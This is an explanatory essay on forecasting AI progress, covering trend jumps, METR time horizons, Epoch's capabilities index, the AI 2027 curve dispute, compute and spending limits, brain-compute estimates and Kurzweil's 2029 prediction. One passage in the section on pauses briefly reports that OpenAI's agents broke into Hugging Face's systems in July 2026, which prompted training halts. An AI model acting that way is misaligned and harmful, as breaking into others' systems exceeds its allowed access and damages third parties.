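Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took five, so the record jumped 95 years ahead of the trend.

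The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a century. Many of these come from sparse or noisy records, where a large departure from the fitted line means little. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that the researchers judged to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The table lists five of them.

| Event | Measure | Jump |
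|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 years |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 years |
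| Ceramic superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one of these clear, century-long jumps. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump, so that share is closer to an upper limit than a typical rate. The size of a jump also depends on the curve the forecaster expected. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or a straight line, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola fitted to earlier warships.

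Some jumps happen when smooth progress passes a minimum. Aeroplanes were getting steadily faster before 1919, but they could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic. Once their range was long enough, the transatlantic speed record jumped to reflect years of gains. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the missile's jump, because an unpowered missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. An AI measure such as "jobs done without supervision" could jump for the same reason if nobody used AI for a job until its reliability passed some minimum.

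Fifteen of the 38 trends also had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards instead of a return to the old pace.

Two of the trends, image-recognition errors and the ratings of chess programs, were about AI. Neither jumped by ten years' worth of progress at once, even though a neural network called AlexNet made a famous advance in image recognition in 2012. But a ten-year jump is very large for a fast-moving trend. If a quantity doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, so it would have to rise about 145,000-fold in one step. For AI, watching the growth rate is more useful than looking for ten-year jumps.

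### METR's time horizon

The best-known AI trend of recent years comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. It pays engineers to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed, though for 29 percent of the tasks it relies on an expert's estimate. It then runs each AI model on the tasks and fits a curve. In the simplest version,

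log odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length in minutes),

where α is the model's ability and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are even when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 4 and β = 0.5, that is 2^8, or 256 minutes. Each further gain of 0.5 in α doubles the horizon. Exponential growth in the horizon therefore corresponds to a steady, straight-line gain in α.

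METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, usually rounded to seven months, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months. One reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, finds 4.3 months, with a 95 percent range of 3.7 to 5.1. By any of these estimates, the growth rate rose around 2024.

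It is hard to tell whether the trend has changed again, because the tasks have become too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the task suite as "nearly saturated". In May, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

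An example shows how much information this loses. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes in the January table. METR evaluated Mythos seven months later. By then, the horizon would have grown to about 7 hours with a doubling time of seven months, 11 hours with 4.3 months, and nearly 19 hours with 89 days. Mythos's result of at least 16 hours counts against the slowest pace, but it doesn't settle which of the faster ones is right, since a single strong model can lie well above the trend.

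The same proportional increase in time horizon may also be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute the exponential trend, and their estimates of ability, suitably rescaled, nearly reproduce METR's chart. But the measured growth rate can change because of the tasks, even if AI keeps improving at the same rate. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that.

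Errors that scale every horizon by the same factor matter less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that one possible correction would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, and METR cannot rule out a 60 percent reduction. A 30 percent cut is half a doubling, or about two months of progress at the recent pace.

### Epoch's capabilities index

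Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has no such ceiling yet. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. A forecaster can use it to compare rates of progress but can't say what 150 points means, because the points don't correspond to anything outside the index.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. By AI Impacts' formula, Astra arrived less than a month ahead of the trend. The index's growth rate therefore changed in 2024, like the time horizon's, but has been steady since, with no jump.

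The faster pace may come from a new training technique. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason through a problem step by step before answering. If much of the recent growth comes from this technique, the record before 2024 is little help in predicting how long that growth will last.

### Three kinds of curve through the same points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the exponential trend in METR's time horizons may not last long. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which yearly gains start to shrink, fell on 6 June 2025. The logistic curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

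Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the logistic. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, so a few recent models with long horizons outweigh all the others, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

Results from later models have refuted this first curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 214 minutes, so the curve's ceiling can't be much above seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared.

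Ge and colleagues' second model has held up better. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning. The first passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. In this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as basic abilities began to improve more slowly, so the product of the two curves looked exponential. Kurzweil's chain of paradigms works the same way, except that Ge and colleagues don't assume another paradigm will follow. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's tasks stopped giving reliable measurements two months before the forecasts diverged. Epoch's index kept rising through September, which is some evidence against a plateau, but it doesn't measure the same thing as METR's tasks.

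*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's newer data, with ability growing linearly, quadratically, as a power of time, or towards a ceiling. All four fit about equally well, which makes the choice of curve look even less certain. The table shows the average date at which each curve reaches two time horizons at 50 percent success.

| Path of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
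|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power of time | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The three rising curves give dates that differ by ten months for the first horizon and two and a half years for the second. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data barely changed the author's starting estimate of that date, so they contained almost no information about it. A METR researcher replied that data from older models, going back to 2019, would probably favour the straight line or a slightly faster power of time. The author added those models and still couldn't distinguish between the four shapes.

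*Think Fast* (2026) ran into the same difficulty with a different set of horizons, which measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Of the three curves it compared, an exponential explained 87 percent of the variation, a hyperbola 82 percent and a straight line 46 percent. When the researchers repeated the fit on resampled data, the exponential changed little, but the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity varied widely. These results rule out a straight line for the horizon and give a practical reason to prefer the exponential, but the gap between 87 and 82 percent is too small to reject the hyperbola.

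Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* takes aim at the logistic forecast in particular. The blog grants that every exponential must level off eventually, but observes that forecasters keep announcing the moment too early. For years, official forecasts had the growth of solar power about to flatten, and UN projections did the same for falling birth rates. If nobody understands what drives a trend, the post recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its simplest mathematical form,

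chance of lasting another x years = age / (age + x).

AI's "scaling era" began around 2019, so the trend is seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent.

The formula's estimate is only as reliable as the age entered for the trend, and that age depends on what the forecaster counts as the same trend continuing. Growth has been rapid in some form for seven years, but the faster pace since 2024 is only about two and a half years old. The formula gives a 44 percent chance that this faster pace ends within two years.

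### The curve in *AI 2027*

The sharpest argument over the choice of curve concerned *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. A statistical model of when AI would become a superhuman programmer accompanied the story. In one version of this model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. The first takes 4.5 months, so all of them together take

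4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last, the horizon grows hyperbolically, with an exponent b of about 0.15 in the growth equation. A computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that the horizon then becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. A reader tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave 2026 as the single most likely year for a superhuman programmer. The forecasters had chosen the 10 percent figure by judgment, with no margin of error. At 5 percent the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 15 percent after 30.

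Titotal also objected that the recent speed-up in METR's data is poor evidence for this curve, since many other curves speed up too. Two of the forecasters, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally include uncertainty about it. They dropped one argument for acceleration and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but kept their main conclusion that superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also defended using judgment where data are missing. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a third party's review, attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model must match past data.

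The forecasters make a reasonable case for some acceleration. They say that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) accepts a version of this argument because an AI that could do any human task would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must outpace an exponential at some point. But METR adds that there is little data on how strongly it will do so, and that the AI Futures model is highly sensitive to this.

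Infinite horizons don't require an explosion in ability, either. If very long tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than fairly long ones, steady gains in ability (α) will make the horizon grow faster and faster. Difficulty would then level off for the longest tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian found it does between 2 and 30 minutes. This supports a curve that eventually bends upward, but it gives no reason to start the bend in 2025 or to fix it at 10 percent.

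### How long can the inputs keep growing?

Since the data can't choose between the curves, it helps to look at what has been driving them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the time horizon to computing power. They assume that the horizon depends on the amount of computing used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. In growth rates,

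horizon growth = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency).

Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. If that is the main bottleneck, efficiency grows at some multiple r of the growth in experimental compute. When both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g,

horizon growth = γ × (1 + r) × g.

Under this theory, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. To check that γ is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the algorithms stay the same within each family. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, levelling off somewhat at the top. They consider this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

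OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. When Whitfill and colleagues put those projections into the equation, the projected date for AI to complete one-month tasks with 50 percent success moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent success, the delay was seven years, because more of the remaining progress would have to happen during the period of slower growth.

Spending is the input with the clearest limit. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies plan to invest 77 percent more than the year before. At that rate, their annual investment would pass $7 trillion in 2030 and reach about $124 trillion in 2035, roughly what the world economy now produces in a year, so growth in spending has to slow well before then.

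The equation gives a rough estimate if we assume that compute grows as fast as spending multiplied by price-performance. With spending up 77 percent a year and AI chips improving by 49 percent, compute grows 2.6-fold annually. If spending stayed level, compute would grow by only 49 percent a year, about two-fifths of the earlier growth on a logarithmic scale. A doubling time of 4.3 months would then lengthen to between 10 and 11 months. The four companies' investment also pays for buildings and for serving customers, so this is more an illustration than a forecast, but it shows how much of the recent pace may depend on rising budgets.

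Electricity supply is another limit. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres puts the largest at about 946 megawatts, while the United States uses roughly 500 gigawatts on average. If the largest site doubled its power every year, it would use as much as the whole country does now in about nine years. More efficient chips and training spread over several sites would delay the point at which power becomes a constraint, but local limits on power lines and permits could make it come sooner.

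Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, may reach its own limit sooner. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January figures, predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing budgets, but once that share is large, the training can grow only as fast as the budgets do.

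### AI that speeds up AI research

AI doing AI research could cause an upward break in the trend. Whitfill and colleagues leave this out of their main model by treating computing power as the only bottleneck. In an appendix, they let research depend on labour as well, which adds a term for labour growth to the equation for horizon growth. If AI systems supplied that labour, the horizon could grow faster even while computing power grew at its old rate.

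Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Even if the figure is accurate, the effect would be modest. If the AI-led work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If AI led 90 percent, research could go ten times as fast under the same assumptions, so the effect could arrive late and then grow quickly.

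An outside test gives a lower estimate of what AI can do alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Epoch's index also shows no clear acceleration so far, since its rise of 16 points a year is barely above the earlier trend.

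### Breaks by choice

Developers can also stop on purpose, and in 2026 some did. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in late September, after further incidents, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

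A short pause in progress hardly shows on a long-run curve. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, a two-week pause leaves it about 7 percent lower than it would have been, and a six-month pause leaves it at less than 40 percent of its expected level. If growth then resumes at the old rate, the curve moves later by the length of the pause. If a company instead withholds a finished model while improving it in private, the record stays flat until the release and then jumps, because charts of AI progress normally use release dates.

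METR's chart of the trend may even have helped to interrupt it. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped to build support for slowing AI down, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Forecasters of solar prices don't face this problem, because their charts don't persuade manufacturers to stop making panels.

### Does a trend need an explanation?

A common objection to this curve-fitting is that a line through past horizons doesn't identify what makes AI better, so it can't show when the improvement will stop. Astral Codex Ten defends extrapolation but agrees that understanding the process is best where possible. Its example is the airspeed record. A good engineer could have worked out that ramjet engines would reach their limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next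 kind of engine.

One argument for simple extrapolation is that forecasters who think they understand a process often do worse than those who just extend the trend line. Experts had reasons when they repeatedly and wrongly predicted the end of solar growth. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts produced realistic error bars for dozens of technologies without explaining why any of them improved. Detailed explanations are also more likely to overfit. Ge and colleagues had a sensible causal story about reasoning models, but too little data to test it.

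The reply is strongest over short periods, because the AI series are only about seven years old and changed pace partway through. For the next year or two, a simple trend is probably the best starting point. Beyond that, calculating the inputs shows what would have to happen for the trend to continue, which the curve alone can't show. Anyone who extends the present pace of AI progress to 2030 is assuming that four companies will by then invest $7 trillion a year, or that better algorithms and AI researchers will make up the difference.

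## Turning a curve into a date for AI

Even if a trend continues exactly as expected, the forecaster must still decide what level it has to reach before AI counts as human-level. The forecaster can't get this threshold from the trend's past values, so Kurzweil took his from neuroscience.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Kurzweil got his figure of 20 million billion calculations per second from one multiplication:

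10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16.

He counts connections because he thinks the brain does most of its calculating there, and he considers the result more likely too high than too low. The method also requires a guess at how many computer calculations equal one signal across one connection, and he assumes one.

Moravec started instead from a job that computers could already do. The retina at the back of the eye detects edges and movement in about a million patches of an image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

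10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain, or 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure.

The weak point of Moravec's method is the scaling from retina to brain. In an earlier version, recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he scaled by number of neurons instead of size and got 10^13. Both versions assume that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing for its size as the retina does.

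The most thorough review of such estimates is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith finds it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, or FLOP/s, would be enough to match the brain. That range comes mainly from modelling the brain's mechanisms, as Kurzweil did. He gives less weight to scaling up from one region, such as the retina, because it is uncertain how much computing would fully replicate what that region does, and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Estimates based on recent neural-network models of retinal neurons are higher, but he treats them as even weaker evidence.

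Physics suggests an upper bound on how many operations the brain can perform per second. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that.

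Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and sees less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. It is also easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that a mind requires it, because a machine might do the same tasks more efficiently than a brain does.

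### What a tenfold error costs

Kurzweil knew that others' estimates differed from his, but he argued that even errors of several powers of ten would move his dates by only a few years. The table tests this claim by showing when $1,000 of hardware reaches each threshold. The last two columns start from the average AI chip at the end of 2025, which provided 88 trillion 16-bit operations per second per $1,000. A doubling time of 1.7 years is the recent pace for AI chips, and 2.5 years is about midway between Epoch AI's figures for record and typical graphics chips.

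| Operations per second | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 2013 | already passed | already passed |
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 2016 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10^15 (probably enough, for Carlsmith) | 2019 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 2023 | 2039 | 2045 |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's range) | 2025 | 2043 | 2051 |
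| 10^21 (Carlsmith's unlikely extreme) | 2036 | 2065 | 2084 |

Kurzweil is right that the brain estimate matters little on his own curve. That curve rises tenfold in about three years around 2023, so a threshold ten times higher would delay the date only to 2026. But the same error adds between five and six years if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, the recent pace, and more than eight years if it doubles every 2.5 years. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain spreads the date over 12 years on Kurzweil's formula, 23 years at the recent pace and 33 years at the slower one. Kurzweil could treat the estimate as a detail only because his curve was so steep, and hardware has not followed that curve.

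The threshold also includes a price of $1,000, which has even less to do with neuroscience. A company would pay far more than that for the equivalent of a skilled employee. With a budget of $1 million, any given level of computing power is available ten doublings earlier. At the recent pace, that moves the date for Kurzweil's threshold from 2039 to about 2022.

### Hardware without a mind

Large companies could therefore have bought Kurzweil's brain equivalent several years ago, and human-level AI didn't follow. Nor did it follow when hardware passed other thresholds. In the 1980s, Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to reach his first estimate, 10^13 operations per second, by about 2020 or 2030. The best graphics chips probably offered that much computing power for $10,000 by about 2010. In 2020 Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform roughly 4 × 10^17 operations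 per second, which is 20 times Kurzweil's figure and above the top of Carlsmith's range.

These cases show that the date when hardware matches the brain is a poor guide to when AI will. They don't refute the brain estimates, because a fast enough computer still needs the right software, enough memory and fast enough connections between its parts. AI could even arrive before that date, since software more efficient than the brain's could run on less powerful hardware.

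Kurzweil knew that hardware alone was not enough, and he planned to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. Researchers could start by freezing a brain and imaging it one very thin slice at a time. He expected that by 2030 they would send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living brain to record its connections.

AI advanced without a detailed scan of a brain. Developers instead trained large neural networks on huge quantities of text, and later trained them to reason by trial and error. Kurzweil partly foresaw this. In 2001 he wrote that computers would be able to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, and could then read all of the world's literature. He had the order reversed, because language models learned to understand text by reading vast amounts of it.

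In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) answered the software problem differently, arguing that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He expected cheap computers to be powerful enough in the 2020s. This was a very good hardware forecast, since $1,000 of AI chips reaches his threshold of 10^14 instructions per second in about 2026, if one 16-bit operation counts as one instruction. The growth of neural networks supports his general point, because the methods behind today's AI were impractical on the computers of the 1990s. But faster hardware made better software possible by letting developers train larger systems, and his threshold measures only the computing power needed to run a system that has already been trained.

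### From running a brain to training one

Training an AI system takes far more computation than using it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that used about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and about 10^19 in training, a billion times as many. For trained systems, the forecaster has to ask when developers will be able to afford the training.

Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's, built a forecast around that question in her 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. An anchor is a biological quantity that stands in for the unknown cost of training. One of hers is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, it comes to

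10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations.

Cotra's most demanding anchor is all the computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41 operations. For the middle anchors, she starts from a neural network of roughly the brain's power and estimates how much training it would need. She gave each anchor a weight, then extended trends in chip prices, algorithms and spending to estimate when someone could afford each amount of computation.

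Ajeya Cotra's median date for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now used a lower threshold: AI that could automate research, which might be enough to bring about the rest. Part of the ten-year change therefore came from the lower threshold rather than from new information about the curve.

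Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known criticism in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that how much one needs is almost no guide to how much the other needs. A single new idea about how to build AI could also change the requirement by a large and unpredictable factor.

Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for training, and her anchors cover 17 powers of ten. This is a fair reply to the charge that she ignored software, but the choice of anchors and weights is still a matter of judgement. The largest training runs passed the simplest anchor, 10^24 operations, by about 2022 without producing a human-level system. This is evidence against that anchor, although Cotra had given it little weight.

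Her approach is still an improvement on Kurzweil's, because it estimates a date for something developers have to pay for. It also gives a probability distribution instead of a single year. But this added realism requires extrapolating more trends, any of which could stop holding.

### What does a height on the graph mean?

Yudkowsky's objection applies to more than brains. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that extending a steady line for another year or two often works, but argues that nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to which ability.

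Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word in a text, so lower is better. A forecaster might extrapolate its decline accurately, but no one could say in advance what perplexity corresponds to a given standard of chess. Developers have to train the model and then see how well it plays. The same is true of more dangerous abilities. Better algorithms make charts of training computation even harder to interpret, because they change what a given amount of computation can achieve.

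This is a strong objection to Kurzweil's curve and to any forecast based on an abstract quantity, but it is weaker against a measure based on tasks. METR's time horizon, for instance, is measured in human working time, so a reader has some idea of what a higher point means. In its original model, the AI Futures Project used these horizons to work out how much computing power and algorithmic progress AI would need to replace a company's programmers. It therefore based the threshold on the observed performance of AI systems instead of on neurons.

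Some of the gap remains, because the forecaster still has to decide how long a horizon an AI programmer needs. A straight extension of METR's recent trend reaches 125-year tasks almost four years after one-month tasks, compared with the 23 years between the dates for the two ends of Carlsmith's range. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, so they are weak evidence of when AI could do the work of a lawyer or a hospital manager, who has to deal with people and with goals that nobody has written down. A forecaster who wants a date for AGI has to use judgement to extend the trend to such work.

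### How good is Kurzweil's record?

Kurzweil has made this kind of judgement many times. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. To write them, he had to infer from a computing trend what people would be able to do with computers.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer rated the statements in random order, and one finished all 172. A second group rated them through the volunteering site Youtopia, under less careful conditions. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results of a later exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Dan Luu, an engineer and blogger, checked a Wikipedia list of predictions that an admirer had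 cited as evidence of 86 percent accuracy.

| Who judged | Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 in all | 86% | – |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers in Slashdot's report | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia list | 7% | – |

Kurzweil counts 115 of his predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. No outside assessment comes close to that total. The outside scores also differ widely because they depend heavily on how strict the judge is and how a paragraph is divided into separate predictions.

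A percentage alone doesn't measure skill, because some predictions are much harder than others. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, but wondered whether the second deserved any credit. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100 percent, which Caplan earned by betting conservatively against other people's bold claims. Armstrong concludes that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That seems fair for the 2009 predictions, since many were specific and far from obvious in 1999. It would be generous for the 2019 predictions, since the volunteers rated 52 percent of them plainly false.

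Many of Kurzweil's misses for 2019 concern virtual reality. He expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images good enough to make a caller seem physically present, and a convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available. A reader who commented on Armstrong's results found that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology, as he did with life expectancy, but did better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps, for example, reached roughly the level he described, though some only just in time for 2019. His 2029 date for AGI is partly a software forecast, so this record is mildly encouraging for it.

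Luu thinks the method is at fault because Kurzweil looks at the shape of a curve without asking what produces it, and rounds the evidence up until it fits. Luu recalls that around 2000, people who worked on chips generally expected the unusually fast progress of those years to be temporary, and lecturers said so in undergraduate classes. Someone who had asked them would have avoided extrapolating a double exponential.

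A kinder interpretation is that Kurzweil predicts the right events but expects them too early. If his predictions come true ten years late, his AGI date becomes 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expected in 1999, it becomes 2059. Little evidence supports either rule. Some predictions, such as the one about touch, were still far from true in 2019. Others came true for unrelated reasons. He expected most meetings and most teaching to be remote by 2019, and both briefly were in 2020 because of the pandemic.

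### The 2029 date

In 1999, Kurzweil first named 2029 as the date for AGI. In RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), he recalls that Stanford held a conference on the forecast, where the roughly 1,000 attendees expected it to take a hundred years rather than thirty. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* notes that his 2024 book kept the date. In the Korean newspaper report *커즈와일 “2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질 것”*, Cha writes that Kurzweil told a San Francisco conference in April 2026 that AGI will arrive by 2029 at the latest.

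The predicted date has stayed at 2029, but it has been used for two different events. One is a machine passing the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and can't tell the machine from a person. The other is a machine being able to do everything a person can. A machine could pass for human in conversation years before it could do every job, so in 2029 a supporter and a critic of the prediction might both claim to have been right.

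Other 2026 forecasts also depend on the milestone they use. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks its users when AI will pass each of two sets of tests. The easier set, for "weakly general" AI, includes a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and a video game. The harder set, for the "first general AI system", adds a robotics task, assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

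| Forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | AI that can do anything a person can | 2029 at the latest |
| AI Futures Project (Daniel Kokotajlo) | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
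| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The 2028 forecasts are for narrower achievements than Kurzweil's, so they don't confirm his forecast. The survey asks about an achievement closer to the one he predicts, and its date is much later. The difference is larger than it looks because the survey's date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80 percent chance. If half of that 80 percent falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is only about 40 percent.

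AI Futures relies on trends more than the others do, and its dates have moved the most. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports that the group's December 2025 model put the automated coder in May 2031, about four years later than its earlier work had. Within months, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar change. The group's next update moved the dates slightly earlier. Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* discusses a further move towards shorter timelines and disagrees with the group about the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027. Zvi puts it at somewhat under 50 percent, which implies that AI Futures puts it at 50 percent or more.

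Such large swings are uncomfortable, but a forecast tied to recent data should change when the data do. The Metaculus users and the survey panel can use trends or ignore them, and combining many people's judgements protects their forecasts from the faults of any single curve. The forecasters can still share mistaken ways of thinking, however. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

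Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept his date of 2029 for 27 years, even though AI chips now provide only about a thousandth of the computing power per dollar that the formula once supporting it predicted. If AGI does arrive in 2029, he will have been right when most experts were not. But if chips keep improving at their recent pace, $1,000 of them will then provide less than a fortieth of the computing power he thought a brain required. Developers will have reached AGI by spending billions of dollars on training rather than by waiting for a cheap computer to match the brain.
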